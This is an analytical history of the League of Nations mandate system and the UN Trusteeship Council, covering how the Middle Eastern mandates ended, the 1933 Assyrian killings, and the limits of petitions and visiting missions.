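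The Commission then had to decide what to recommend. Britain governed Iraq through a treaty with Faisal, and its representative admitted that "very considerable pressure" had so far failed. Iraq badly wanted to join the League, so Lugard proposed warning it that a country capable of such an injustice would probably not qualify. The French member, Martial Merlin, protested that this would make the League a "bargainer and a blackmailer", and Orts came to agree with him. Rappard suggested demanding the return of the property, but the chairman wanted to leave Iraq free to offer something else. The Commission finally recommended that the Council ask Britain to ask Iraq to redress the wrong without delay.

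The Council agreed in 1929, and Britain passed the request on. The petitioners had a strong case, Britain's support and a clear finding in their favour, but Iraq did not return the houses, and it still joined the League in 1932. The supervisors could put pressure only on Britain, which by then no longer fully controlled the Iraqi government that had wronged the petitioners.

### Where the powers gave way

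The Commission was more successful when it asked for smaller changes. In 1922 it drew attention to the border between Belgian Ruanda and British Tanganyika, which cut through the kingdom of Rwanda, and Britain gave up the disputed district. South Africa had required missionaries in Ovamboland to promise to support its policies and to encourage Africans to seek work in the territory. The Commission questioned this in 1926, and by 1928 South Africa had dropped the requirement. Neither power gave up much, which is probably why they agreed to the changes.

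The famine that struck eastern Rwanda in 1928 was far more serious. According to Gallagher, the Commission's attention forced Belgium, which had reacted slowly, to send food. That presumably saved lives. But Belgium also had local chiefs conscript people to grow food, and the Belgian member of the Commission defended this as native tradition. Nearly all the chiefs were Tutsi and the conscripts were Hutu, a division that Belgian rule had largely created. The Commission congratulated itself on bringing Belgium into line, although by 1930 some 40,000 people had died and another 100,000 had fled.

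### Who owned South West Africa?

South Africa had wanted to annex South West Africa in 1919, and it kept acting as if the annexation had happened. In 1922 it passed an act that took over the territory's railways and harbours in "full dominion". The Commission objected year after year, and in 1928 it again asked South Africa to bring the act into line with the mandate, which South Africa eventually did.

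Jacobus Christian's treason case raised the same issue. In 1924 South Africa's highest court considered whether anyone could commit treason against a state that held only a mandate. It upheld Christian's conviction, reasoning that South Africa had enough sovereignty inside the territory for the crime to exist. Two years later, a border agreement with Portugal stated that South Africa possessed sovereignty there, subject to the mandate. The Commission kept asking what this meant, and in 1929 the Council adopted a report stating that sovereignty in the traditional sense did not lie with the mandatory power.

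The Commission defended the same principle elsewhere. In 1922 it resolved that the native inhabitants of B and C mandates should have a different national status from the mandatory power's own nationals. New Zealand's Solicitor-General had already advised that Samoans were not British subjects, because New Zealand had not annexed Samoa.

This dispute could seem to matter only in law, since South Africa governed the territory much as it liked. In 1928, for example, the Commission found that South Africa's Colour Bar Act, which kept Africans out of many jobs, was incompatible with the mandate. South African officials continued to favour whites anyway.

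But the uncertain title worried people with money at stake. In the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923), the Commission warned that some investors were reluctant to lend because they thought a mandate could be revoked. The French representative asked whether France would get its money back if it guaranteed a loan to the Cameroons and then lost the territory.

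The Commission never tried to take South West Africa away from South Africa, but it repeatedly rejected South Africa's claims to own the territory, and it published those rejections. South Africa's opponents used them decades later, when the territory's status came before the UN and the International Court of Justice.

### Japan and the Palestine White Paper

Supervision weakened after Germany, which had been the most persistent critic of the other powers' mandates, announced its withdrawal from the League in 1933. Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that the full Assembly then stopped discussing the Commission's reports. Only the Council still reviewed them, and the newspapers had less to write about.

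Japan had given notice earlier that year, after the League condemned its conquest of Manchuria. It held the Pacific islands north of the equator on the League's behalf, so its departure raised the question of whether a state outside the League could keep a mandate. Japan argued that it had received the islands from the victors of the war, not from the League. The Council did not pursue the question, and Japan kept the islands.

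Japan kept sending annual reports until 1938, even though its departure from the League had taken effect in 1935, probably because reporting took little effort and made its claim to the islands look respectable. In the early 1930s the Commission asked whether expensive harbour works on Saipan had a military purpose, since the mandate banned naval bases. Japan said they did not, and the Commission had no right to send anyone to check. By the late 1930s Japanese settlers outnumbered the islanders.

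Britain changed its policy in Palestine with the White Paper of May 1939, which limited Jewish immigration to 75,000 people over five years and required Arab consent for any further immigration after that. It also planned restrictions on land sales and an independent, majority-Arab state within ten years.

The Commission examined the White Paper that June. All seven members present agreed that its policy did not fit the interpretation that they, Britain and the Council had always given the mandate. They split over whether the mandate allowed a new interpretation. Four thought its terms ruled the policy out. The other three, from Britain, France and Portugal, thought circumstances justified the policy as long as the Council did not oppose it.

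In the 1920s the Commission refused to consider Arab complaints against the terms of the mandate. In 1939 a majority of its members used the same terms to oppose Britain's White Paper, which met some of those complaints. Gallagher calls this habit "deep textualism", meaning that the Commission stuck to the founding documents and often gave too little weight to events in the territories. The Council had not yet considered the Commission's opinion when war broke out in September. Britain went ahead with the White Paper, which remained its policy in Palestine until shortly before its rule there ended.

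### What did it amount to?

Sean Lester, the League's acting Secretary-General, wrote in the preface to its 1945 study that supervision had helped to raise standards of colonial administration in the mandates and elsewhere. He was defending the League while governments were deciding what should replace it, but even he noted that some people wanted supervision to be more effective and more independent of national control.

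Pedersen makes no such claim about standards. She argues, as she told the Toynbee Prize Foundation, that the League moved part of the government of these territories into the international realm, where other states, campaigners and the inhabitants themselves could argue about it. Over time, that affected which kinds of rule seemed legitimate. She first noticed the effect outside the mandates, in the British colony of Hong Kong, where Britain introduced legislation on child slavery partly for propaganda and partly to keep the League from interfering.

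Gallagher notes that petitions rarely won redress, but that they attracted publicity and gave scattered exiles a cause to organise around. On Pedersen's account, they sometimes changed what a mandatory power wanted to do as well as what it could do. The Samoan petition won nothing it requested, but it put on record that most Samoan men had asked to govern themselves.

Greenberg doubts that this mattered much to the people in the territories. In his reading, officials mostly went on burning villages and plundering resources, and learned to describe what they did in the language of the civilising mission. He argues that imperial governments found the Commission useful because its recognition made them respectable to other Europeans, even if it sometimes criticised them. South Africa's photograph albums and the Commission's satisfaction with Belgium over the famine in Rwanda are good examples.

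The cases mostly support Greenberg on the treatment of the inhabitants. The Commission won small changes and some food aid, but it did not prevent the second shelling of Damascus or the shootings in Apia, and it could not get one group of houses returned. Pedersen's argument is stronger on law and legitimacy. South Africa could use a hearing to look respectable, but it also had to answer questions about sovereignty in public, and its answers stayed on record.

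It is harder to say how much those arguments weakened empire in the long run. By the 1940s, colonial rule was losing respectability in many places, including colonies that no international body had ever supervised. In the early 1930s, the political scientist Ralph Bunche, who later worked on trusteeship at the UN, tried to isolate the League's effect by comparing French-mandated Togoland with the neighbouring French colony of Dahomey. He found only modest differences in how France ran them. Such a comparison can test whether supervision improved government, but not whether the arguments in Geneva also made colonial rule in Dahomey harder to defend, and Pedersen's thesis depends on that wider effect.

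## How the Middle Eastern mandates ended, 1932–1948

Iraq was the only one of the fourteen mandates to become an independent state under the League, according to the Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*. Britain asked for Iraq's independence, and the Commission agreed reluctantly. The other A mandates ended in the 1940s, after the Commission had stopped meeting. France resisted giving up Syria and Lebanon, so these are the first cases in which the supervisors might have forced a mandatory power to leave.

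### Britain asks to leave Iraq

Britain spent heavily to put down an Iraqi revolt in 1920. It then installed King Faisal and governed through a treaty due to lapse by 1928. In 1925, the League's Council awarded Iraq the northern province of Mosul, which Turkey also claimed, on condition that the treaty run for another 25 years unless Iraq joined the League first. The League, which supervised the mandate, had therefore lengthened Britain's commitment, and Iraqi membership in the League became the quickest way to end it.

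In 1927 Britain promised to back Iraq's League membership in 1932 if the country made good progress. Iraqi nationalists were not satisfied, and in 1929 Britain, which had its own reasons to hurry, dropped the condition. Greenberg writes that British policymakers were tired of the cost of the occupation and the Commission's oversight. In introducing its interview with Pedersen, the Toynbee Prize Foundation writes that Britain preferred a pliant client state to "nagging charges in Geneva".

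Britain settled the terms of its future influence before the League considered Iraq's independence. Under *The Anglo-Iraqi Treaty of 1930*, it kept air bases near Basra and west of the Euphrates for 25 years, and could station troops at Mosul and at Hinaidi, near Baghdad, for up to five years. British forces could cross Iraq by road, rail and river. Any foreign instructors for the Iraqi army had to be British, and its weapons had to be the same types as Britain's. In a war, Iraq would open its ports, railways and airfields to Britain. The two governments agreed that these arrangements did not constitute an occupation.

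### The League's conditions for release

The Council asked the Commission what conditions any mandated territory should meet before release, and whether Iraq was fit to stand alone. Norman Bentwich (1933), in *The Termination of the A Mandates*, described the "remarkable spectacle" of a British representative trying to persuade a sceptical Commission that Iraq no longer needed British guardianship. Bentwich, a professor of international law, had served as Attorney-General in Palestine under the British mandate, so he knew the system from the guardian's side.

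Three members wrote papers on the general question of ending a mandate. Van Rees considered a mandate a kind of contract, which the Council could end only if the mandatory power asked. Lugard thought that only the mandatory power could judge whether the new state was ready. The Count de Penha Garcia, who had replaced Freire d'Andrade as the Portuguese member, argued that the mandatory power would remain morally responsible afterwards, so its initiative or consent mattered a great deal. On all three views, a territory that wanted independence first had to convince the mandatory power.

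The Council approved the Commission's conditions on 4 September 1931. As the League of Nations study sets them out, the territory had to have:

- a settled government that could keep essential services running;
- the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
- the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
- enough money for the normal needs of government;
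- laws and courts that gave equal and regular justice to all.

The new state also had to guarantee to the League that it would protect racial, linguistic and religious minorities, allow freedom of worship and missionary work, and respect the debts, treaties and legal rights it inherited. It had to restore the special legal privileges that foreigners had held under the Ottomans, unless the powers concerned agreed to another arrangement. Bentwich thought this last demand illogical, since a country would have to accept separate justice for foreigners just as the League found it capable of doing justice to everyone. Iraq avoided the problem by agreeing with the powers on a single court system.

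None of the conditions concerned whether the inhabitants wanted independence. The Commission treated readiness as a question of fact, and Britain supplied most of the evidence on Iraq. The High Commissioner, Sir Francis Humphrys, reported that the number of senior British officials had fallen from 364 in 1920 to 118 in 1931. In 1930 he had commented on only 9% of the 450 ministerial resolutions put before him. These figures are decent evidence that Iraqis were running their own government, though he may have had little to comment on because ministers already knew what he would accept.

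The members worried most about minorities. About half a million Kurds lived in Iraq, mostly in the north, and many were petitioning for their own state. Iraq also had some 40,000 Assyrians, who were Christians and mostly refugees from Turkey. Many Assyrian men had served in British-led forces, which made them unpopular with their Arab neighbours. Humphrys opposed self-governing areas for minorities. He also rejected a proposal for a League representative to live in Iraq and monitor their treatment, arguing that Iraqis would see this as an insult to their sovereignty and that it would keep the country divided.

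The Commission gave way in November 1931, reporting that it had found nothing to prevent Iraq's release, provided that Iraq gave guarantees to its minorities. It called parts of the British treaty unusual but accepted them. Bentwich wrote, "The Commission could not bless, but they would not wound." Refusal would have been awkward anyway, because the members had no practical way to make Britain keep governing Iraq against its will. Bentwich (1931) had earlier reported Orts's suggestion that Britain would remain morally responsible for Iraq's conduct after the mandate ended. Humphrys accepted that responsibility, but nobody said what it would require Britain to do.

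Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Said, signed the guarantees on 30 May 1932. The text appears in Atour's *Iraq Admission to the League of Nations* (2000). Iraq promised all its inhabitants full protection of life and liberty, gave minorities the right to run their own schools and charities, and made Kurdish an official language in Kurdish districts of the north. It could not change these promises unless a majority of the League's Council agreed. If it broke them, any state on the Council could raise the matter, and disputes could go to the Permanent Court. Minorities could petition, but they needed a state to take up their case, as the inhabitants of a mandate did. Iraq joined the League on 3 October 1932.

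### The killing of the Assyrians, 1933

The Assyrians did not trust the guarantees. Soon after the Commission's November meeting, their religious and lay leaders asked the League to help their people emigrate to a country under a Western government or, failing that, to let them settle in French-run Syria. Their young patriarch, Mar Shimun, then went to Geneva to plead for them. In an account that the League of Nations (1933) circulated, he described returning to Mosul in January 1933, going to Baghdad in May and receiving a detention order there in June.

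In July several hundred armed Assyrians crossed into Syria. Many of them came back in early August and fought with Iraqi troops, and each side blamed the other for starting the fighting. The army, under General Bakr Sidqi, then turned on Assyrians who had taken no part in it. The Qatar Digital Library's *Coll 17/16(1) 'Iraq. The Assyrian Crisis'* describes British reports of looting, burnt villages and the murder of prisoners. The worst massacre was at the village of Simele, where soldiers killed about 300 people, most of them unarmed men who had gathered there for safety. Estimates of the total dead start at around 600, and Assyrian estimates run into the thousands.

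Iraq had been a League member for ten months. Its government admitted to excesses but punished nobody, and crowds in Baghdad and Mosul cheered the returning troops. The League set up a committee to resettle the Assyrians outside Iraq. Over several years it considered Brazil and British Guiana before settling about 9,000 of them in Syria. The guarantees brought the case before the League only after the killings, and the League then helped the victims leave Iraq, which had promised to protect them.

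The Commission had been right to worry, but its doubts are a weak argument for keeping the mandate. Britain had bombed Kurdish villages while it was responsible for Iraq, and the Commission often judged people unready for self-government, as it had the Samoans. The League representative whom Humphrys turned down might have helped more than a longer mandate. Someone living in the north could at least have warned Geneva in June or July, although it is hard to say whether the Council would have acted in time.

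### How much control did Britain give up?

After 1932, the Iraqi government had real power. It taxed its own people, ran its own police and commanded its own army, which massacred Assyrians in 1933. But Britain kept the things it most wanted from Iraq, including the air route to India and a large share in the oil company. Bentwich compared the arrangement to the medieval relationship between a client state and its suzerain.

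Britain had given up the daily government of Iraq in 1932, but in 1941 it showed that it could still decide who governed when it thought the matter important enough. After a coup brought the nationalist Rashid Ali al-Gaylani back to power, Britain landed troops at Basra, citing its right of transit under the treaty. After more troops arrived and Iraqi forces surrounded the air base at Habbaniya, the two countries went to war. Britain won within a month, restored a friendly government and kept an occupying force in Iraq until 1947. Its air force stayed at the bases into the 1950s.

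Britain wanted to end the Iraq mandate and the supervisor had misgivings, so this was not a forced exit. The Commission's review did not delay the exit beyond 1932, the year Britain had already chosen. The Council's 1925 decision on Mosul had extended the mandate earlier. The supervisors did influence the terms in the final negotiations. Greenberg credits them with the minority guarantees and with a British agreement to share oil interests with Germany and Italy.

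Supervision may even have hastened Britain's exit, if Britain left partly to escape the Commission's questions. In that case, the Commission helped to end a mandate that it would have preferred to continue. The wish to escape supervision probably had some effect, but Britain did much the same in Egypt without any League supervision. It declared Egypt independent in 1922 while keeping troops there and reserving control of defence and imperial communications. Cost and nationalist resistance were apparently enough to make such an arrangement attractive.

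### France signs treaties and does not ratify them

Iraq's release made it harder for France to keep Syria and Lebanon. In June 1931 the French representative, Robert de Caix, told the Commission that France planned to replace the mandate with treaties. The members were doubtful again. Rappard could find nothing in the latest annual report to justify moving so fast, and complained that France wanted to free Syria before it was politically mature. He pointed out that Syria had less parliamentary experience than Iraq and that France had divided it into separate administrations. De Caix replied that it would be "morally difficult" to refuse Syrians what Iraqis had received.

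In the early 1930s the pressure on France to leave came mainly from Syrians, and the supervisor was not adding to it. In 1933 Syrians rejected a treaty that left France too much control, and at the start of 1936 a general strike closed shops and schools in the main cities for about fifty days. France agreed to negotiate, and a new left-wing government in Paris signed treaties with Syria in September and Lebanon in November. Under terms roughly like Iraq's, both countries would become independent after three years and join the League, while France would keep military bases under a 25-year alliance.

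Syria's parliament ratified its treaty, but France never did, and the League had no means of making it do so. The French army and the colonial lobby opposed the treaties, and as war with Germany came closer, the government grew less willing to reduce its control over the eastern Mediterranean. In 1939 France suspended the Syrian constitution and ceded the district of Alexandretta to Turkey, hoping for Turkish friendship.

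### From promises to bombardment, 1941–1945

After Germany defeated France in 1940, French officials in Syria and Lebanon followed the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany. British troops and General Charles de Gaulle's Free French invaded in June 1941. To win over the population, the Free French promised both countries independence, and Britain publicly endorsed the promise. The Free French proclaimed Syria independent that September and Lebanon in November, but they kept control of the police, customs and locally recruited troops. They justified this by arguing that the mandate legally continued until the League released France from it, though the League's Council, which supervised the mandate, had not met since 1939.

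Nationalists won the 1943 elections in both Syria and Lebanon. On 8 November the Lebanese parliament removed every reference to French authority from the constitution. Three days later, the French delegate, Jean Helleu, had the president, the prime minister and several other ministers arrested, and he installed a president of his own. Strikes and demonstrations spread. Britain, which had far more troops in the region than France, warned that its soldiers would declare martial law and free the prisoners if France did not release them by the morning of 22 November. France released them that day, and the elected government returned to office.

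Over the next year, France handed over most of the administration but kept the local troops. It refused to give them up until Syria and Lebanon signed treaties protecting French bases and France's economic and cultural position. In May 1945 it landed reinforcements in Beirut. Strikes turned into fighting, and on 29 May French forces began to shell and bomb Damascus, as they had first done nearly twenty years earlier. The 1945 attack killed several hundred people.

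On 31 May the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons that, after an armistice to evacuate British and American civilians, the centre of Damascus had come under its heaviest shellfire yet. Hansard (1945) also records the message that the prime minister, Winston Churchill, had just sent to de Gaulle. In it, Churchill said Britain had ordered its commander in the Middle East to intervene, and he asked France to cease fire and withdraw its troops to barracks. Eden said Syria's government had reminded Britain that it had endorsed the promise of independence. Churchill gave de Gaulle a different reason, that the fighting endangered communications for the war against Japan.

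The French complied. The Ashburton Guardian's *Cease Fire in Syria* (1945) reported that people in Paris expected their government to have no choice but to do so and found the situation humiliating. De Gaulle blamed the whole crisis on British interference, and Churchill felt obliged to answer him a few days later in *Prime Minister Churchill's Speech in Commons on Syria and Lebanon* (1945). Britain had not made the Syrians fight, though de Gaulle's suspicion was understandable because Britain had long wanted influence in the Levant. In August France transferred the local troops to the Syrian and Lebanese governments and lost its main means of control.

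### The Security Council's vetoed draft, 1946

French and British soldiers were still in Syria and Lebanon at the end of 1945. France and Britain agreed in December to withdraw, but they planned to keep some forces in Lebanon until the UN had organised security in the region, and nobody knew when that would be. Syria and Lebanon, both founding members of the UN, complained to its Security Council in February 1946. The Council had eleven members, and any of the five permanent ones, including France and Britain, could normally veto a decision.

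The United States proposed a mild resolution expressing confidence that the foreign troops would leave as soon as practicable and calling for negotiations to arrange this without delay. Seven members voted for it. France and Britain did not vote because they were parties to the dispute. The Soviet Union thought the wording too weak and cast the first veto in the Council's history. France and Britain then said they would carry out the majority's wishes anyway.

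The last foreign troops left Syria in April 1946, and the French left Lebanon by the end of the year. France got neither the bases nor the privileged position it had demanded, so it gave up far more than Britain had in Iraq. At its last meeting, in April 1946, the League welcomed the end of the mandates for Syria and Lebanon.

### What made France leave?

The Syrians and Lebanese made French rule hard to sustain, and their elected governments would not sign the treaties France wanted. If they had signed, Britain would have had no crisis to settle. But the Syrians and Lebanese probably could not have expelled the French army in 1945 on their own. France still had artillery and aircraft, and Syria's government was asking for British help. British force ended the crisis, as it had in Lebanon in 1943.

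The UN's contribution came later and was smaller. By February 1946 France had lost the local troops and British soldiers outnumbered its own, so it was already leaving. The Security Council debate helped replace an open-ended stay in Lebanon with a definite departure date, but this affected only the last months of an exit that Britain had largely decided.

Still, the mandate may have mattered in a way that has little to do with supervision. France also used violence in Algeria in May 1945, killing thousands of people after an uprising around the town of Sétif, and no outside power intervened. Algeria is an imperfect comparison because France treated it as part of France and hundreds of thousands of settlers lived there. Morocco and Tunisia, French protectorates with their own rulers, were more like Syria, and France stayed in both until 1956.

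The League had recognised Syria and Lebanon as provisionally independent in 1919, and France had repeatedly promised to complete the process, so other states could treat their independence as an international matter. By 1945 both countries had sent delegations to San Francisco, where governments were drafting the UN Charter. Hansard (1945) records that one member asked in a Commons debate on 30 May what the San Francisco conference could mean if the dispute continued. The N.Z. Press Association's *Britain Acts* reported that the United States had also sent Paris a note of concern. This fits Pedersen's argument that the mandates changed which kinds of rule seemed legitimate. But Britain also had an army in Syria and a war to supply, and without those its sympathy might have had little effect.

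### Transjordan and Palestine

Transjordan, the land east of the River Jordan, came under the Palestine mandate, but Britain governed it separately through the Emir Abdullah. It became independent in May 1946 under a treaty that Britain had signed with Abdullah two months earlier. Britain kept troops there and went on paying for Abdullah's army, the Arab Legion, which a British officer commanded until 1956. No supervisor had pressed Britain to grant independence. Britain did so because it wanted a dependable ally, and it gave up rather little in return.

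In Palestine, Britain ended up with no such ally. After the war, Jewish armed groups fought to overturn the immigration limits Britain had set in the 1939 White Paper, while Arabs opposed any loosening of them. In July 1946 one of these groups, the Irgun, blew up part of the King David Hotel in Jerusalem, which housed the British administration, and killed 91 people. Britain had about 100,000 troops in Palestine while it was short of money and fuel at home. The United States pressed Britain to admit more Jewish refugees to Palestine but would not help keep order there.

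In February 1947 Britain referred the question of Palestine to the UN. The League had dissolved and Britain had not placed Palestine under trusteeship, so no international body was supervising the mandate. The General Assembly, in which all UN members had a vote, appointed a special committee. The committee agreed unanimously that the mandate should end soon. A majority recommended dividing Palestine into an Arab and a Jewish state, with Britain running the country during a two-year transition.

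Britain did not intend to stay that long. It announced in September that it would withdraw, and it refused to enforce any plan that Arabs and Jews did not both accept. In November the Assembly voted for partition and asked Britain to leave by August 1948. Britain left on 14 May, in the middle of a civil war, without handing power to any government. The UN had wanted an orderly transfer but could not make Britain provide one.

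Syria and Lebanon come closest to a forced exit, although British force did most of the work.

| Exit | Guardian wanted to stay and could have | Supervisor called for it to go | It gave up real control | It would have stayed longer without the supervisor's pressure | No stronger party supplied the force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1932 | No, Britain wanted to end the mandate | No, the Commission had doubts | Partly | No | Yes |
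| Syria and Lebanon, 1946 | Yes, until Britain intervened | Only in 1946, in a vetoed draft | Yes | Perhaps by some months | No, Britain supplied it |
| Transjordan, 1946 | No, Britain preferred an alliance | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Palestine, 1948 | No, Britain no longer wanted to stay | Yes, but after Britain had said it would leave | Yes | No | Yes |

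## The UN Trusteeship Council and its powers, from 1945

The General Assembly approved trusteeship agreements for eight mandates in December 1946, two months before Britain referred Palestine, another mandate, to the UN. Nauru and Japan's former Pacific islands followed in 1947. In 1950 the Assembly added Somaliland, an Italian colony that had never been a mandate, which made eleven trust territories. South Africa refused to place its mandate, South West Africa, under trusteeship.

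### New powers

Chapters XII and XIII of the UN Charter contain the trusteeship rules. They made "progressive development towards self-government or independence" a goal for every trust territory. This goal was new for territories in Africa and the Pacific, because the League's Covenant had mentioned independence only for the A mandates. But the Charter set no dates for reaching it. The goal also had to suit each territory's circumstances as well as its people's wishes, and a governing state could argue that self-government inside a larger country was enough.

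The Trusteeship Council also had tools that the League's Commission had lacked. It could send visiting missions to inspect a territory and report back. It could accept petitions, which people could send directly to the UN instead of giving them to the government they were complaining about. Its rules allowed anonymous petitions but, like the League's, normally excluded disputes that a court could hear. Petitioners could also ask to speak at the Council's meetings, and Britain, which had opposed such hearings in the 1920s, now had to attend them.

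The Commission's members had served as individuals, whereas the Trusteeship Council's members were governments. Half of them administered trust territories and half did not. In June 1954 the administering members were Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, New Zealand and the United States, and the other members were China, El Salvador, Haiti, India, Syria and the Soviet Union.

This made the questioning much less polite. According to the *Trusteeship Council Fourteenth Session Official Records*, New Zealand's delegate complained that the other side often cross-examined a territory's representative "like a witness in court". Belgium's delegate thought members were asking questions to stir up controversy rather than to learn.

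The Trusteeship Council decided by simple majority, whereas a single government could usually block a decision in the League's Council. The administering states could still block a decision by voting together, because a tied motion failed. In 1955 a petitioner from the French Cameroons asked the Council to reconsider its refusal to hear him. Six members voted for him and six against, so the refusal stood.

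### What still depended on consent

Like the Commission, the Council could only make recommendations, and it had no penalties for an administering authority that ignored them.

The governing state's consent also mattered at almost every stage. No state had to place a territory under trusteeship, and the terms and any later change to them required its consent. A state that already held a territory could therefore largely write its own agreement. Only the agreement for Somaliland set a date for independence, ten years after the trusteeship began. Italy had lost the colony in the war and wanted it back, so the Assembly had much more bargaining power with Italy than with Britain or France.

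The Charter also allowed an administering authority to use a territory's facilities and volunteer forces for international security. This was a step back from the B and C mandates, which had banned military bases.

Visits had to take place "at times agreed upon with the administering authority". In 1954 the Assembly asked for a special mission to British and French Togoland, two neighbouring territories in West Africa, to study whether they should unite. The United Nations' *Article 87* study for 1955–56, part of a series on how the UN applied each article of the Charter, reports that France refused, arguing that the Charter allowed only regular periodic visits. The Council gave the job to the regular mission due in 1955. When that mission's special report reached the Council, France said the matter did not directly concern it.

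The petition procedure had a similar weakness, because the Council had to examine petitions "in consultation with" the administering authority. In July 1955 France banned the Union des Populations du Cameroun, a party that wanted independence and the reunification of the French and British Cameroons. France then declined to comment on petitions from the party or its members, and in 1957 Britain did the same. The United Nations' *Article 87* study for 1957–59 records that the Council's petitions committee left 82 petitions unexamined in early 1958 for this reason, and another 59 the next year. The Council reported the problem to the Assembly but did not examine the petitions without the two governments. A government could largely shut a party out of the written procedure by banning it.

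### The strategic exception

American forces had captured Japan's mandated islands in the Pacific during the war, and US military leaders wanted to annex them. Annexation would have been awkward for a government that had long criticised other countries' empires. The Charter offered an alternative by letting a trusteeship agreement designate all or part of a territory as a "strategic area". In these areas the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, carried out the functions that the General Assembly had elsewhere.

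The Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands was the only trust territory designated as strategic. Its agreement, which the Security Council approved in April 1947, let the United States close areas for security reasons and decide how far UN supervision applied inside them. The Soviet Union could also veto any change to the agreement, including its termination.

The Security Council left routine supervision to the Trusteeship Council, so the islanders could still petition it and receive its missions. In April 1954, after fallout from a hydrogen bomb test fell on inhabited atolls, Marshall Islanders petitioned for an end to the tests. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the United States continued testing there until 1958.

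By the 1970s the petition procedure had weakened further. According to the United Nations' *Article 83* study, the Trusteeship Council considered 53 petitions and heard 50 speakers from 1969 to 1978. It took note of the petitions in batches and passed no resolution on the substance of any of them. The Security Council took no action on the reports it received.

In 1974 a member of the islands' congress told the Trusteeship Council that the American High Commissioner could veto local laws, and asked the Council for a recommendation on this. The High Commissioner replied that in five years the congress had passed only three bills over his veto. When the Soviet delegate asked what happened to such requests, the American delegate said that the relevant department in Washington considered the Council's resolutions. France, usually an ally of the United States on these questions, suggested that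 somebody should tell the Council the results.

### How much attention could a petition get?

By August 1959 the Council had dealt with 3,956 petitions containing specific complaints and more than 12,000 others that were anonymous or raised general questions. It usually considered the general ones when it discussed the relevant territory's annual report.

The specific petitions arrived very unevenly. The Council dealt with 21 in the summer of 1958 and 841 a year later. The 1959 session had 48 weekdays, from 2 June to 6 August. If members had spent eight hours a day on petitions, each petition would have received about 27 minutes. They also had to consider several annual reports and the reports of two missions.

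A committee of six members, three from administering states and three from non-administering states, did most of the work of examining petitions. More than 700 of the petitions in 1959 came from the French Cameroons, and the Soviet delegate said the committee had not really examined them because France had not co-operated. France answered that it had looked into the complaints and had made a representative available.

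The United Nations' *Article 87* study for 1960–66 gives similar figures for the following year, when the Council passed 80 resolutions covering 448 petitions. Many of these simply referred the petitioner to the administering authority's reply. In 1961 the Soviet delegate called the process "a mere formality", which seems fair. The Council abolished the committee in 1962, when only ten petitions were left to consider.

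Each territory as a whole received rather more time. In 1956 the Council's two regular sessions covered about 93 weekdays, or roughly eight for each of the eleven territories. The League's Commission had averaged about three meetings per report in the autumn of 1924. But the Council's information was often old, because it normally took up a report on an African territory a year or more after the period the report described.

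The Council also normally sent a mission to each territory about every three years. A mission usually had four members, two from administering states and two from other states, and local officials assisted them while they travelled. The table gives the length of one visit to each territory and the number of specific petitions up to August 1956, excluding petitions that concerned two territories.

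| Territory | Specific petitions, 1947–56 | Days in the territory (year of visit) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Somaliland | 704 | 20 (1957) |
| French Cameroons | 703 | 32 (1955) |
| French Togoland | 289 | 19 (1955) |
| Tanganyika | 184 | 40 (1957) |
| British Togoland | 165 | 16 (1955) |
| British Cameroons | 84 | 17 (1955) |
| Ruanda-Urundi | 70 | 22 (1957) |
| Pacific Islands | 30 | 28 (1956) |
| Nauru | 19 | 4 (1962) |
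| New Guinea | 10 | 35 (1956) |
| Western Samoa | 8 | 13 (1956) |

The mission spent forty days in Tanganyika, which had about nine million people, or one day for every 225,000. It spent four days in Nauru, or one for roughly every 1,100 people. Over a three-year cycle, the mission was in Tanganyika about one day in 27. That is very little, but the League had never sent a general inspection to any mandate.

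New Guinea and Somaliland each had more than a million people, yet Somaliland sent seventy times as many petitions. Somaliland had active political parties, while most New Guineans could not write and had no party to write for them, so the gap does not show that New Guineans had fewer complaints. Visiting missions were especially useful in places like New Guinea because delegates could talk to people who would never have sent a petition.

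Visiting missions could still miss much of the population. The United Nations' *Article 87* study for 1967–69 mentions a request from New Guinea that the next mission include a woman, so that women leaders could speak to her away from the men.

### The Ewe go to New York

The Ewe, a people of the West African coast, lived in British Togoland, French Togoland and the neighbouring British colony of the Gold Coast. The border between the two Togolands separated farmers from their fields and divided families. In 1947 Ewe organisations petitioned the UN to bring their people under one administration. That December they sent Sylvanus Olympio, a businessman from French Togoland, to the Trusteeship Council near New York, where he became the first petitioner it heard.

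Britain and France opposed unification. They offered to make the border easier to cross and to set up a joint commission where officials and local representatives could discuss common problems. The Council welcomed these proposals and asked the two governments to consider further steps. It also told its first mission to West Africa to look into the question in 1949, but the border did not change.

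The hearing still helped Olympio and his colleagues. An African politician had argued in public against two colonial powers, and they had had to answer him. His party could tell its supporters that the UN was listening, and it could organise for a mission's visit. Its opponents, some with French support, soon sent their own petitions and speakers. By August 1956, more than a quarter of the specific petitions the Council had dealt with concerned one or both Togolands.

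When the 1955 mission toured the two territories, it received more than 200,000 communications, most of them slogans and statements for or against the political options. The mission passed on fewer than 100 to be circulated as petitions and kept the rest for its own information. Writing to the mission was therefore almost useless as a way to get a reply from the UN, but it was impressive as a political campaign, since somebody had to persuade so many people to write or sign.

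French officials favoured Olympio's rivals, and in 1954 a French court convicted him of a currency offence, which barred him from standing for office. The UN remained open to him, and he kept returning to New York. In 1957 the Assembly sent a commission to French Togoland at France's invitation, then elected a commissioner to supervise a new election there. Olympio's party won in April 1958, and he became prime minister.

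The 1947 hearing was only partly responsible for this. Olympio's party already had a following, having won the territory's first assembly election in 1946, and in the late 1950s France was also giving its other African territories more self-government. But the UN gave his party an audience during its worst years, and later an election that French officials did not supervise alone. The campaign never achieved its original aim of uniting the Ewe, because British Togoland joined the Gold Coast, which became independent as Ghana in 1957.

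### From the Council to the Assembly

Olympio's supporters got more from the Assembly than from the Trusteeship Council, and this was increasingly typical. The Charter put the Council under the Assembly's authority for all the non-strategic territories. The administering states had half the votes in the Council but, in 1954, only six of the 60 in the Assembly. By the end of 1960 the UN had 99 members, five of which still administered trust territories. Seventeen countries had joined that year, sixteen of them in Africa.

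Even with a large majority, the General Assembly could only make recommendations to the administering states. It could, however, tell the Council what to study, elect people to observe votes, and hear petitioners itself in its Fourth Committee, which dealt with colonial questions.

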